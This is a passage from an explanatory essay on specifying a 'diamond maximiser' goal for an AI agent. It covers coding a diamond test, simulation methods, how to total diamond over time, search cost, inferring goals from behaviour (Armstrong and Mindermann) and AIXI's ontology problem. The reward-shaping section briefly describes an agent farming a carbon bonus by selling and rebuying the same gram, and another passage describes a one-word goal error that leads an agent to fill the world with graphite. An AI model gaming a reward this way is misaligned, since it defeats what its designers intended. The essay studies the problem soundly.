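Adamantane has the opposite problem. Its ten carbon atoms form the same cage that repeats throughout a diamond crystal, with hydrogen atoms around the outside. Four of the carbons have three carbon neighbours each and the other six have two. None has four, so the molecule scores zero. Chemists call adamantane the smallest diamondoid, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it should count as diamond.

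Changing one word of the definition can also make it select the wrong material. Early drafts had "three" instead of "four". Each carbon atom inside a layer of graphite is bonded to exactly three others, so the code with three 6s instead of four would select graphite and reject the interior of every diamond. The wrong version is two characters shorter than the correct one, and the mistake can't be detected from its length or form.

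A test that looks only at an atom's immediate neighbours cannot distinguish diamond from some other forms of carbon. One is tetrahedral amorphous carbon, a disordered material that resembles a frozen liquid. In *Billion atom molecular dynamics simulations of carbon at extreme conditions*, Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues (2021) prepared a sample on a computer that reproduced an experimental result in which 86.4% of the atoms have four-neighbour bonding. Another is BC8, a crystal that theory predicts carbon will form at pressures above ten million atmospheres. Jon Eggert, a scientist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2024), says that BC8 has the same perfect tetrahedral arrangement of nearest neighbours as diamond but lacks the planes along which diamond splits. *Body Centered Cubic Carbon bc14* describes another predicted crystal, about as hard as diamond, in which every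 atom has four carbon neighbours.

### What the repairs cost

To exclude neopentane, the test can require each of the four neighbours to have four carbon neighbours of its own. The condition in the third line of the code becomes

```
all(x.Z == 6 and [b.Z for b in x.bonds] == [6,6,6,6] for x in [a]+a.bonds)
```

This repair adds 26 characters, or 208 bits. Neopentane now scores zero because its outer carbons fail the test. The smallest branched molecule that would still score 1 has 17 carbon atoms and is so crowded that chemists do not appear to have made it. The repair also excludes another layer of surface atoms from every crystal's count, which is negligible for a gemstone but severe for a two-nanometre cube.

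Counting adamantane as diamond requires a different test, which searches for its cage of ten carbon atoms and twelve bonds. Writing each bond as a pair of digits takes 24 digits, or about 80 bits, and the search for matching groups of atoms adds several more lines. Somebody first has to decide whether a molecule with ten carbon atoms is diamond, which the original six-word goal doesn't specify.

The test could exclude bc14, one of the predicted crystals, by rejecting any structure with rings of five bonded atoms. Bc14 has such rings, while the smallest rings in diamond have six atoms. BC8 would still pass, because its rings also have six atoms. The easiest way to tell BC8 from diamond is by the positions of the atoms, so the test needs some geometry.

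### How physicists find diamond in a simulation

Physicists who simulate crystals face the same problem, because their programs often output only the atoms' coordinates, but they want to know which atoms belong to which material. They often use common neighbour analysis, which gives each pair of neighbouring atoms a three-digit code. The digits are the number of neighbours the two atoms share, the number of bonds among those shared neighbours, and the length of the longest chain of those bonds. In a face-centred cubic (FCC) crystal, such as copper, every atom has twelve neighbours and forms a pair with code 421 with each of them.

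Applied directly, the tool fails on diamond, because two bonded atoms in a diamond have no neighbours in common. Including more distant atoms doesn't help much. An atom's second-nearest and third-nearest neighbours lie at similar distances, and a slight strain or some heat is enough to mix them up. Maras, Trushin and colleagues (2016), in *Global transition path search for dislocation formation in Ge on Si(001)*, got around this by using the fact that a diamond crystal consists of two interleaved FCC lattices. They classify an atom as follows:

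1. Find the atom's four nearest neighbours.
2. Find the four nearest neighbours of each of those atoms, leaving out the original atom. In diamond this gives twelve second neighbours.
3. Calculate r, the average distance from the original atom to the twelve, and treat two atoms as neighbours if they are closer than r(1 + √2)/2.
4. Calculate the code for the original atom paired with each of the twelve. If all twelve codes are 421, the atom is in ordinary cubic diamond. If they match hexagonal close packing instead, it is in hexagonal diamond, a rarer form that stacks the same layers differently.

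The cutoff in step 3 is halfway between the first two neighbour distances of an FCC lattice, r and √2 r. Because it scales with r, the user has no parameters to adjust. Maras and colleagues report that small displacements of the atoms do not affect the result. The user also has to decide whether to separate cubic from hexagonal diamond, and recording that decision takes one bit.

The program OVITO, which displays the results of simulations, includes this method and refines it for surfaces. Its *Identify diamond structure* function sorts atoms into seven classes, three for cubic diamond, three for hexagonal diamond and one for everything else. For each type of diamond, one class is for atoms whose first and second neighbours are all in place, and the other two are for nearby atoms with missing or displaced neighbours. A user can therefore choose to count a crystal's surface as diamond. If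 the test considers only carbon atoms, it still counts none of adamantane's atoms, because the extra classes apply only near an atom with a complete set of neighbours and adamantane has no such atom.

Maras and colleagues developed the method for a model of 80,000 silicon and germanium atoms, which form the diamond structure without any carbon. They used it to hide the perfect crystal so that only the defects remained visible. A diamond maximiser that checked only the shape of the lattice would accept silicon, so the test still needs to check that Z = 6.

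The element check must also cover the neighbours. In a neopentane molecule, the second neighbours of the central carbon are twelve hydrogen atoms. With standard bond lengths of 0.154 nanometres between carbon atoms and 0.109 between carbon and hydrogen, these hydrogens lie close enough to the FCC pattern to produce all twelve 421 codes. The central atom of this gas molecule would therefore pass as diamond again. Requiring all 17 atoms to be carbon removes this error.

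| Test | Input it needs | Length in bits | Neopentane | Adamantane | BC8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four carbon neighbours | Elements and bonds | 808 | 1 | 0 | Passes |
| Same condition for the neighbours | Elements and bonds | 1,016 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Lattice geometry, with all 17 atoms carbon | Elements and positions | about 5,000 | 0 | 0 | Fails |

The last length is an estimate for a compact Python program of about 600 characters. The program finds each atom's neighbours by measuring its distance to every other atom, which takes around 10^18 measurements for a billion atoms. Sorting the atoms into small boxes first makes the work proportional to the number of atoms, but adds several lines to the program. This is the same trade-off between length and running time as in the formulas for π.

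Few physicists write any of this themselves. *Local structure characterization in particle systems* (2026), a review of such methods, highlights four software packages callable from Python. A script that uses one of them can identify diamond in a line or two, but it is that short only if the package's own code isn't counted. Even the diamond routine in mdapy, one of the four, imports its neighbour search and common neighbour analysis from other files.

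None of these methods is perfect in difficult conditions. *Extreme Metastability of Diamond and its Transformation to BC8 Post-Diamond Phase* (Nguyen-Cong, Willman and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up simulation in which a tiny fraction of atoms were labelled as BC8 at the start of a run, before any BC8 had formed. The paper attributes this to the violent motion of atoms at high temperature and pressure. A diamond maximiser would count the mislabelled atoms, even though there are few enough for a physicist to ignore.

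### Without a list of bonds

The geometric test replaces "has a bond to" with "is one of the four nearest atoms", so it doesn't use a list of bonds. This works in a crystal but not in general, since every atom has four nearest atoms whether or not it is bonded to them.

A distance cutoff is the simplest substitute. OVITO's *Common neighbor analysis* has a mode that treats two atoms as bonded if they are closer than a cutoff, and its instructions warn that the cutoff must suit the crystal. Carbon atoms in diamond are 1.54 ångströms from their nearest neighbours and 2.52 from the next ones, so a cutoff of 2 ångströms separates the two groups and takes only a few characters to write. But the right cutoff depends on pressure. An atom in ordinary diamond has 16 others within 2.7 ångströms. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues counted an average of 27.1 within that distance in amorphous carbon squeezed to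 about 12 million atmospheres. Diamond at that density would have its second neighbours at about 2 ångströms, right at the cutoff. For liquid carbon, there may be no good cutoff. According to *The transformative capability of quantum-accurate machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025), atoms in the liquid can have many different local arrangements.

A deeper definition would refer to the electrons, since they form the bonds. Electrons have no definite positions in quantum mechanics, but every point has an electron density ρ, the average number of electrons per unit of volume. The Canadian chemist Richard Bader built a theory of atoms and bonds on this quantity alone. The density peaks sharply at each nucleus. A path that starts at almost any point and always follows the steepest increase in ρ ends at a nucleus. Bader defined an atom as a nucleus together with all the points whose paths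 end there.

Where two of these regions meet, there can be a point where the gradient of ρ is zero (∇ρ = 0) and the density is at a minimum along the line towards the two nuclei but at a maximum across it, like the height of the ground at a mountain pass. One path of steepest ascent leads from this point to each nucleus, and the two paths together form a bond path. Bader proposed that two atoms are bonded if a bond path connects them while the forces on the nuclei are in balance. To identify covalent bonds, he also checked whether electrons had gathered between the nuclei, which a negative ∇²ρ at this point indicates. In diamond, the rule correctly gives each carbon atom four bond paths.

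Critics argue that bond paths also appear where there is no bond. In one of their examples, a helium atom sits inside the cage of an adamantane molecule. Calculations show bond paths from the helium to four of the carbon atoms, even though the molecule would be far more stable with the helium outside. Another example is biphenyl, two flat rings joined by a bond. When the rings lie in the same plane, bond paths connect pairs of hydrogen atoms that many chemists believe repel each other. Bader's side replied that these contacts lower the energy of the hydrogen atoms involved, and that talk of repulsion relied on imaginary intermediate stages. He later wrote that a bond path is not the same thing as a chemical bond, but an indication that two atoms are bonded. That distinction makes the rule harder to refute, but less useful to a programmer who needs a yes or no for each pair of atoms.

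Linus Pauling's older definition avoids these cases by referring to stability. Pauling counted atoms as bonded when the forces between them hold together a group stable enough for a chemist to find it convenient to treat as a molecule. This definition works well for people but would be very poorly suited to a program, because the code would have to specify what a chemist finds convenient.

For diamond under ordinary conditions, all these definitions give each carbon atom the same four neighbours. They differ for unusual molecules and at extreme pressures. Bader's rule still lengthens the test, because a program that follows the electron density uphill and checks for bond paths might fill a page, or 10,000 to 20,000 bits, about the estimated length of the laws of physics.

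The test would also have to find the nuclei. If the world program outputs quantum fields, the test can look for lumps of positive charge a few millionths of a nanometre wide, with six times the charge of a proton. But in an exact calculation nuclei, like electrons, don't have definite positions. Bader's rule, as chemists normally use it, starts from fixed nuclei, so the test would have to go through the possible arrangements of nuclei, count the diamond in each and average the counts, weighted by probability.

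### At the end, over time or forever

The test returns the amount of diamond at one moment, but "as much diamond as possible" does not specify which moments count. For example, one plan might produce a tonne of diamond immediately and keep it forever, while another produces nothing for 100 years and then has three tonnes forever.

| What the goal totals | Immediate tonne | Three tonnes later | Better plan |
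|---|---|---|---|
| Amount after 120 years | 1 tonne | 3 tonnes | Three tonnes later |
| Sum over 120 years | 120 tonne-years | 60 tonne-years | Immediate tonne |
| Endless sum, no discount | Infinite | Infinite | Undecided |
| Endless sum, discounted by 5% a year | 20 tonne-years | 0.4 tonne-years | Immediate tonne |
| Long-run average | 1 tonne | 3 tonnes | Three tonnes later |

If the test counts only the diamond that exists at a deadline, the agent has no reason to make diamond early or to preserve it afterwards. Summing the amount over a fixed period rewards an early start, but what happens after the period still doesn't matter. Summing forever removes the deadline, but then any plan that keeps even one atom of diamond forever has an infinite total. Discounting makes the totals finite, but at 5% a year it makes anything that happens in a thousand years almost worthless. A long-run average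 ignores any finite delay, so an agent could postpone its first diamond by a billion years without lowering its score.

Another rule is to compare running totals and prefer the plan that eventually takes the lead for good. In the example, the later plan takes the lead after 150 years. But two plans could keep overtaking each other forever, and the rule would not rank them. The agent sketched on Arbital uses a finite time horizon, which avoids infinite totals but requires someone to choose how long the horizon is.

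These choices barely affect the length of the goal. If the diamond test is a function and the world program outputs a list called `history`, the final amount of diamond is `diamond(history[-1])`, which takes 20 characters, and the sum over time is `sum(diamond(s) for s in history)`, which takes 32. The two differ by only 96 bits, at 8 bits per character, but choosing one over the other can reverse the ranking of two plans. For a whole universe, the goal must also specify what counts as one moment, because in relativity, observers who move differently disagree about which distant events are simultaneous.

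### A billion carbon atoms for a nanosecond

Measurements from a real carbon simulation show how little of the computation goes to the test. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues ran the simulation on Summit, then the world's second most powerful supercomputer, to find out whether amorphous carbon would turn into BC8 at about 12 million atmospheres and 5,000 degrees. They needed the answer to plan expensive laser experiments.

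The sample had 1,024,192,512 carbon atoms, weighing about 2 × 10^-14 grams in total. The simulation advanced in steps of half a millionth of a nanosecond and covered about one nanosecond in total, divided between three temperatures. This took 24 hours on 4,650 of the computer's nodes, which contain 27,900 graphics processors. Each atom required 1.731 million arithmetic operations per step, so two million steps for a billion atoms come to about 3.5 × 10^21 operations.

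Even this calculation was simplified. According to OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operated Summit, direct quantum calculations can handle no more than about 1,000 atoms for 10,000 steps. The team instead used a formula that calculates the force on each atom from its neighbours within 2.7 ångströms. They had fitted it to quantum calculations and reported agreement to within 5%. The formula describes an atom's surroundings with 55 numbers and combines these singly and in pairs, which requires 1,595 fitted coefficients. At ordinary computer precision, the coefficients take about 100,000 bits, six times the estimate for the exact laws of physics, even though the approximation covers only carbon. But it runs far faster than a direct quantum simulation.

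| Part of the calculation | Length in bits | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Four-neighbour test on one saved state | 808 | about 5 × 10^9 |
| Geometric test on one saved state | about 5,000 | up to 10^13 |
| Simulation of one nanosecond | about 100,000 for the force coefficients alone | 3.5 × 10^21 |

The operation counts for the tests are rough estimates, and the four-neighbour test assumes that the bonds are already known. Under these assumptions, the simulation takes hundreds of billions of times as many operations as the test. Running the geometric test after every step would increase the work by less than 1%. In Kt, however, the whole simulation adds only about 72 bits, less than a tenth of the length of the four-line test.

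The experiments use laser targets a millimetre across and a tenth of a millimetre thick. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues estimate that such a target contains about 10^19 atoms, ten billion times as many as the simulated sample. At the same speed, Summit would need about 27 million years to simulate one nanosecond of it.

In the simulation, the amorphous carbon turned into BC8 in about 0.2 nanoseconds. The four-neighbour test would count close to a billion atoms in the final state as diamond, all except those at the boundaries between crystals, although the correct number is zero.

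The test would also need information that the simulation never produced. The saved files, about 70 gigabytes for each recorded moment, contained the atoms' positions, velocities and energies but not their bonds, so somebody would have to choose a cutoff and build a list of bonds. Every particle would meet the condition Z = 6 because the programmers had put only carbon into the simulation. A world program that computed the same sample from quantum fields would not identify atoms or elements in its output. The test takes only four lines because it starts from labelled atoms, and any code needed to find and label them counts towards the length of the goal.

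## From a short goal to a plan

The diamond test scores a state of the world that already exists. A diamond maximiser also has to choose which state to bring about, so its program must search for the plan with the highest score. The search adds very little to the program's length, but it can multiply the running time beyond what any computer could handle.

### Searching for the best outcome

Suppose S is a finite list of outcomes and U is a utility function, here a program that takes an outcome and returns a number. The following program prints the best outcome:

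1. Generate the list S.
2. Run U on the first outcome, and store the outcome and its score.
3. Run U on each later outcome in turn. If its score is higher than the stored score, store this outcome and score instead.
4. At the end of the list, print the stored outcome.

These instructions are the same for every S and U, so they have a fixed length of c bits. The rest consists of a program for S and a program for U, and we can use the shortest of each. Since the whole thing prints the best outcome,

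K(best outcome) ≤ K(S) + K(U) + c.

This holds for the prefix version of K. In Python, steps 2 to 4 are `max(S, key=U)`, which takes 13 characters, or 104 bits.

The proof fails if the list is infinite, because the program never reaches step 4. There may also be no best outcome, since an infinite universe might always have room for more diamond. U must also return a number for every outcome in finite time, and that number must have finitely many digits, because no program can always tell whether two endless decimals are equal.

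The program above also needs a rule for ties, and it keeps the first of several outcomes with equal scores. The bound applies only to that outcome. If a million outcomes share the top score, an arbitrary one may take 20 more bits to specify. The same problem affects quantilizers, agents that pick at random from, say, the best 1% of plans to avoid extreme ones. A quantilizer's program is hardly longer than a maximiser's, but if there are 2^100 plans, the one it picks will usually take about 93 bits to specify.

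For a diamond maximiser, S is a list of possible plans, and the score of a plan is the amount of diamond that the world program produces when the agent follows it. The best plan has a description of about 22,000 bits (16,000 for the laws of physics, 5,000 for the geometric test and perhaps 1,000 for the search), plus whatever it takes to describe the starting state. The plan itself could fill a billion pages. Such a short description is unusual, because almost all texts of that length have no description shorter than themselves.

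The starting state can be by far the largest item. An agent on the actual Earth needs to know where the carbon is, and a list of the Earth's atoms takes 10^51 bits. Given the world program and the starting state, however, specifying the best plan takes only the test and the search, which are about 6,000 bits together.

### Intricate plans with short descriptions

In *Complexity of value*, Yudkowsky describes the idea that an AI would need a large amount of data in its utility function to do the right things without looking at humans any further. People discussing this idea online disagreed about whether a complicated outcome requires a complicated goal.

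One participant argued that simple goals lead to enormous complexity. Their example was an agent that wants to fill the universe with "orgasmium", hypothetical matter that feels as much pleasure as possible. The agent would have to travel between galaxies, farm stars, master nuclear fusion and defeat any civilisation that got in its way. Others replied that such a project would be intricate but still have a short description, like the Mandelbrot set. One of them gave the bound above, which applies however intricate the best outcome is.

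The first participant answered that any real galaxy-filling civilisation would have a long description, because its methods would depend on the time and space available to it. This is true, but the extra length comes from the galaxy, and the bound already counts it in K(S). The bound is also only an upper limit. A utility function a billion bits long might give its highest rank to an empty universe, which has a very short description.

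A defender of the bound then overstated it by claiming that simple problems never have complex solutions. "Find a root of sin x" is a counterexample, because every integer multiple of π is a root, including π times an integer with a billion random digits. But 0 is also a root, so the example is consistent with the defender's corrected claim that no simple problem has *only* complex solutions. Both sides could agree on that version.

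The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. It takes one sentence to state, but the known proofs rely on a computer to check hundreds of cases. Even so, a short program can check every possible text in order of length and print the first one that is a valid proof. The list of texts is infinite, but the program stops because a proof exists and it doesn't have to compare that proof with the remaining texts.

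The corrected claim holds only for problems whose solutions a program can check. A participant raised an exception by asking about the smallest number that no English sentence of under ten thousand words can describe, which is Berry's paradox again. The precise version, "the first string whose K exceeds one million", fits on one line and has exactly one solution, which by definition has no short program. The search fails because no program can check a proposed solution.

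When asked how a short program could run such a project, one defender suggested AIXItl, Hutter's agent that tries every program up to set limits on length and running time. Both limits could be a googolplex, 10^(10^100), which takes only a few characters to write. The critic replied that a version fast enough to be useful would have to include much more, such as heuristics and better methods of proof. The bound doesn't address this objection, because K doesn't depend on running time.

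### A hundred yes-or-no choices

Suppose a plan consists of 100 yes-or-no choices, and `run(p)` runs the world program with the choices in `p` and returns the final state. One line of Python finds the best plan:

```
max(product([0,1],repeat=100),key=lambda p:diamond(run(p)))
```

The line has 59 characters, or 472 bits, not counting the world program, the diamond test and the library function `product`, which lists the combinations. It runs the world program 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) times. Replacing 100 with 200 leaves the length unchanged but squares the number of runs.

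Even if each run took a single operation, trying every plan with 100 choices would take all the computers that existed around 2001 three months, by Lloyd's generous estimate of their speed. If each run took a day on Summit, as the carbon simulation did, Summit would need 3.5 × 10^27 years. With 400 choices, even one operation per plan would exceed the 10^120 operations that Lloyd calculated for the universe so far. A quantum computer could reduce the number of runs to roughly its square root, about 10^15 for 100 choices, but that number would still double with every two additional choices.

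In Levin's measure, Kt, each choice adds one bit to the total for a search, because it doubles the running time. Storing the plan also adds one bit per choice, and it requires no simulation. Brute-force search is therefore never better than storing the plan, but someone has to know the plan before they can store it.

Some goals allow a much faster search. Suppose the score is a sum of rewards, one for each moment, and each reward depends only on the current state and action. A planner can then use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last moment and records the best total still reachable from each state. With 1,000 possible states, 100 moments and two options at each moment, this takes 200,000 evaluations instead of about 10^30. It doesn't directly help with a world program that tracks every atom, which has far more states than there are plans.

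In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare such differences between goals to the distinction between form and meaning in language. Two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank all ways of behaving in the same order, but one may be easier to compute with. Models of the world can differ in the same way. A driver can leave every bicycle path out of a mental map and still choose the same route. Abel and Ho note that description length and computational complexity have been "somewhat absent" from this work, and suggest both as subjects for further research.

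A longer goal can also make the search easier. Designers often add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping. For instance, they might give a diamond maximiser a bonus for each gram of carbon it acquires. Without a matching penalty for losing carbon, the agent can collect the bonus forever by selling and rebuying the same gram. A 1999 result that Abel and Ho discuss shows how to avoid this. The designer assigns a number to each state and rewards only the change in that number, so that moving backwards loses the reward gained by moving forwards, with an adjustment if later rewards count for less. The best behaviour then stays the same, and the extra bits can help the agent find it sooner.

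However, rewards that depend only on the current state and action cannot express every goal. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and can turn left or right in each. The goal "do the same in both rooms" allows left-left and right-right but forbids left-right and right-left. If each turn in each room has its own reward, there are four rewards. Together, the two allowed plans use each reward once, and so do the two forbidden plans, so both pairs have the same total. The allowed plans therefore cannot both score higher than the forbidden ones. Abel and Ho describe a general theorem to this effect. A reward that also depends on the previous action can express this goal, but the planner must then keep track of more states.

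### The length of a chess player

In another online discussion, one participant made up figures for a program like AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself. The test for checkmate takes 100 bytes, the program that trains the player takes 50,000 bytes, and the trained neural network takes a billion bytes. The participant asked which number is the complexity of the player.

The network's K is at most about 50,100 bytes, or 400,000 bits. The trainer and the checkmate test together produce the network, so they are a description of it, provided the trainer uses a fixed sequence of pseudo-random numbers and gives the same result on every run. K does not include the year that training might take.

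A perfect player has an even shorter program. A position is won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. A program can start from all the checkmates and work backwards with this rule until it can't mark any more positions as won or lost. It needs little more than the rules of chess and a loop. The figure of 100 bytes for the checkmate test is probably too low if the test has to include the rules, but *1K ZX Chess*, a 1982 game for a home computer, fitted most of the rules and a weak opponent into 672 bytes, so a thousand bytes is a reasonable guess for the perfect player.

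| Program | Length in bits | Steps before the first move | Length + log₂ of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | about 8,000 | about 10^46 | under 8,200 |
| Trainer, then the network | about 400,000 | about 10^23 | about 400,000 |
| Stored network | 8 billion | about 10^10 | 8 billion |

The step counts are rough guesses. The one for exhaustive search is based on the roughly 10^44 legal positions in chess. Exhaustive search is the best of the three both by length alone and by Kt, and it also plays better than the network. But all the computers of 2001 together would have needed about two million billion years to run it. People train networks because they have a hard time limit, and with one second per move, only the stored network can play.

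A cleverer method might solve ordinary chess quickly, and nobody has proved otherwise. But in 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who can win from a given position on an n × n board takes exponential time. With any program, the number of steps in the worst case grows faster than n^10, n^100 or any other fixed power of n. Their version of chess has more pieces on larger boards and no rule that declares a draw after a certain number of moves without a capture.

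This proof, unlike the evidence that physics has no shortcuts, doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture. It shows that pursuing a goal with a short description can unavoidably take a lot of computation. Specifying the size of the board adds only about log₂ n bits to the rules and the checkmate test, but no program can find winning moves quickly on every large board.

### Goals and lookup tables

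The billion-byte network's goal can be stated in 100 bytes, although someone who inspected the network might think the goal was very complicated. An online essay suggests comparing the length of a goal with the length of a lookup table, which lists an action for every possible observation. A table for a maze with a million squares and four directions takes two million bits, and most such tables have no shorter description. A table for a larger maze takes more.

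An agent that pursues a goal doesn't need the table. Its designer can set a reward of 1 for the exit and the same small penalty for every other square. A program that takes a map of the maze, recognises the exit and searches for the route with the highest reward can be a few hundred bytes long. The same program also works in a maze a thousand times larger. "Leave the maze" is a short description of what the agent does in each maze.

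The two designs can behave identically until something changes. In noughts and crosses, a table of perfect moves and a program that searches ahead play equally well. If somebody changes the rule for winning, only one line of the search program has to change, but the table needs new entries throughout.

A short description is not enough to show that an agent has a goal. An agent that turns left at every junction has a very short description, but it does nothing to ensure that it can still turn left tomorrow. Shortness also makes mistakes more serious. One wrong entry in a table affects one square of the maze, whereas replacing "four" with "three" in the definition of diamond would lead a powerful agent to fill the world with graphite.

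### Inferring a goal from behaviour

Searching for the shortest description of an agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal, even if a goal is a compressed description of behaviour. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) gives a way to construct a reward function for any policy that picks a definite action in each state. The reward is +1 for the action the policy picks and −1 for every other action. Given the policy, this reward function takes only a few more bits to write, but it amounts to the goal of doing whatever the agent already does.

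*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) examines how badly this affects attempts to learn what people want. In its setup, an observer already knows a person's policy, π, which gives their action in every situation. The observer tries to split π into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which represents how the person turns wants into actions, including any mistakes and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

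Many pairs fit. Applied to the diamond maximiser, their construction gives these:

| Planner | Reward | What a helper maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the best plan | Amount of diamond | Make diamond |
| Follows π whatever the reward is | Always zero | Anything, since every action scores the same |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π picks, otherwise 0 | Copy the agent |
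| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π picks, otherwise 0 | Avoid whatever the agent would do |
| Searches for the worst plan | Minus the amount of diamond | Destroy diamond |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour, so watching the agent for longer, or in more environments, doesn't help distinguish them. Without further assumptions, any reward function might be the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that, whatever a helper does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

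Preferring the shortest pair, a formal version of Occam's razor, doesn't solve the problem either. Applying the planner to the reward in the shortest pair that fits π gives π, so a few extra bits turn that pair into a program for π. A few more bits turn that program into any of the three pairs in the middle of the table. Each of these three is therefore at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair. This assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language that made any chosen pair as short as two bits.

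Counting running time changes little. The planner that ignores its reward takes about as long to run as the policy itself. The planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward might run the policy once for each possible action, but with 1,000 actions this adds only 10 bits to Kt. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe a version that avoids these repeated runs.

### Whether the intended pair is longer

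Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is much longer than the shortest pair, and they give three arguments for this.

First, a reasonable pair contains a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair has to include the strength of this effect for each person and product. Second, people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one set of judgements takes more bits. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of inferring preferences from behaviour without finding one.

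A critic replied online that this does not show that the intended pair is longer than the shortest one. Human behaviour is complicated, so every program that generates it is long. Perhaps the shortest such program works by combining the intended planner with the intended reward. If so, the degenerate pairs contain the intended pair and are slightly longer than it. The critic did not claim that this was true, but thought that Armstrong and Mindermann had not ruled it out. The critic also suspected that simplicity was insufficient for other reasons.

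The disagreement is about one quantity. Since the pair determines the policy, the theorem about pairs that Bédard proves gives, up to a constant,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | the shortest program for π).

The last term is the number of bits needed to find the intended pair given the shortest program for the behaviour. It is nearly zero under the critic's hypothesis and large under Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) restates their position in terms of entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and says that the pair contains strictly more information than the policy. That is correct if several pairs are possible, but it doesn't establish whether the intended pair is the shortest.

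For the diamond maximiser, the term is probably small. Its program has about 22,000 bits, including a 5,000-bit diamond test that a reader could find and copy out. There is less reason to expect a small term for a person, because nobody designed the brain with a separate module for its goals. One participant in the discussion said it would be astonishing if people had a reward in their heads that they were trying to maximise. The conjecture therefore seems more likely than not for humans, though no one has proved it.

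Even if the critic's hypothesis is right, the last row of the table remains a problem. Negating both the planner and the reward gives a pair that fits just as well and is only a few bits longer. Switching from one reasonable machine for measuring length to another can change lengths by thousands of bits, so it would be reckless to let a difference of a few bits decide whether a system makes diamond or destroys it.

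The critic objected that the same argument would count against preferring simple theories in physics, because one can construct degenerate physical theories in the same way. One such theory starts with an empty universe and has a single law that lists everything that will ever happen. Another writes the usual laws with a double negation. Yet physicists prefer simple theories, and this works. Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and that dividing the policy into wants and mistakes is a further step. The critic answered that physicists also separate laws from initial conditions, to work out what would have happened if things had started differently.

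The analogy works for the theory with a single law, which gives no guidance about other starting conditions. It is weaker for the double negation. Two versions of physics that differ by a double negation agree about every experiment, including the ones nobody performs, so it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses. But a helper that maximises R and one that maximises −R do opposite things. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* similarly distinguishes modelling people to predict them from modelling them to satisfy their preferences.

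Another suggestion was to use what people say about themselves, for example that they would exercise if they were more rational. But speaking is also behaviour, so all five kinds of pair predict the same words. The observer can use those words as evidence only by assuming that what people say about their preferences tends to be true.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and argue that people must share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and where others are being irrational. These assumptions also have a length. In the online exchange, Armstrong estimated that two bits would exclude the degenerate pairs in the table, but expected other pairs, almost as degenerate, to take their place. Excluding all of those too would essentially mean writing the intended pair by hand.

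## Stating the goal when the laws of physics are not known

The 5,000-bit diamond test reads a list of atoms and their positions, so whoever writes it has to know what the world program outputs. A designer who does not know the laws of physics cannot give the agent such a program, so the agent must find one from its observations. The designer must then write a test that works on whatever program the agent finds, a task called the ontology identification problem.

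### An agent that considers every program

AIXI is the standard mathematical model of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its world. In each cycle it takes an action and receives an input, which consists of an observation and a number called the reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines its choice of action roughly as follows:

1. Keep every program q that, given the agent's past actions, would have printed exactly the inputs it has received.
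2. Give each of these programs the weight 2^−ℓ(q), where ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
3. For each policy, work out the total reward it would collect from each program up to some time horizon, multiply by the program's weight, and add up the results. Take the next action of the policy with the highest sum.

A program of 100 bits therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one of 110 bits that fits the same inputs. The definition takes a few lines and contains no physics, so the designer does not have to specify the laws, which would take 16,000 bits. AIXI's predictions converge quickly to the true probabilities in any environment that a program can generate. However, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) notes that AIXI learns the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it never tries.

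No computer can run AIXI, which *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls the "big crux" of the theory. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, searches through policies instead of hypotheses. Each candidate policy has at most l bits, takes at most t steps per cycle, and outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. AIXItl first checks every proof up to a set length and keeps the policies proven never to overestimate their reward. In each cycle it runs all of them and takes the action with the highest estimate. The length of AIXItl's own program grows only with the logarithm of these limits, but a cycle takes about 2^l × t steps. To include policies as long as the 22,000-bit diamond maximiser, it might have to run 2^22,000 programs per cycle.

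Arbital uses the name AIXI-tl for a simpler agent, which Hutter also describes, that works like AIXI but limits the length and running time of its hypotheses. That agent is the relevant one here because a diamond test would have to find the diamond inside a hypothesis.

### Nothing labelled carbon

AIXI weights a hypothesis only by its length and the inputs it predicts. In Hutter's formal model, the environment program does its calculations on a separate work tape that the agent cannot read. Very different calculations can lead to the same prediction. One program might predict a webcam's video by simulating atoms, while another might compute the images directly from a catalogue of shapes.

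Arbital gives a more extreme example, a program that simulates a large universe in which a superintelligent civilisation evolves and has some reason to predict the webcam's next bits. A utility function that used this program to measure the amount of diamond would have to decode the simulated universe, find the civilisation, decode its thoughts and locate its concept of diamond. Even this would fail if the civilisation had not already worked out the amount.

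Teaching the agent physics does not help with this. Hutter points out that a designer can supply extra knowledge in the first few inputs, and a physics textbook would make the rest of the world much easier to predict. The conditional complexity K(world | textbook) is smaller than K(world). But the textbook is only another input for the programs to predict, and it does not label anything on their work tapes.

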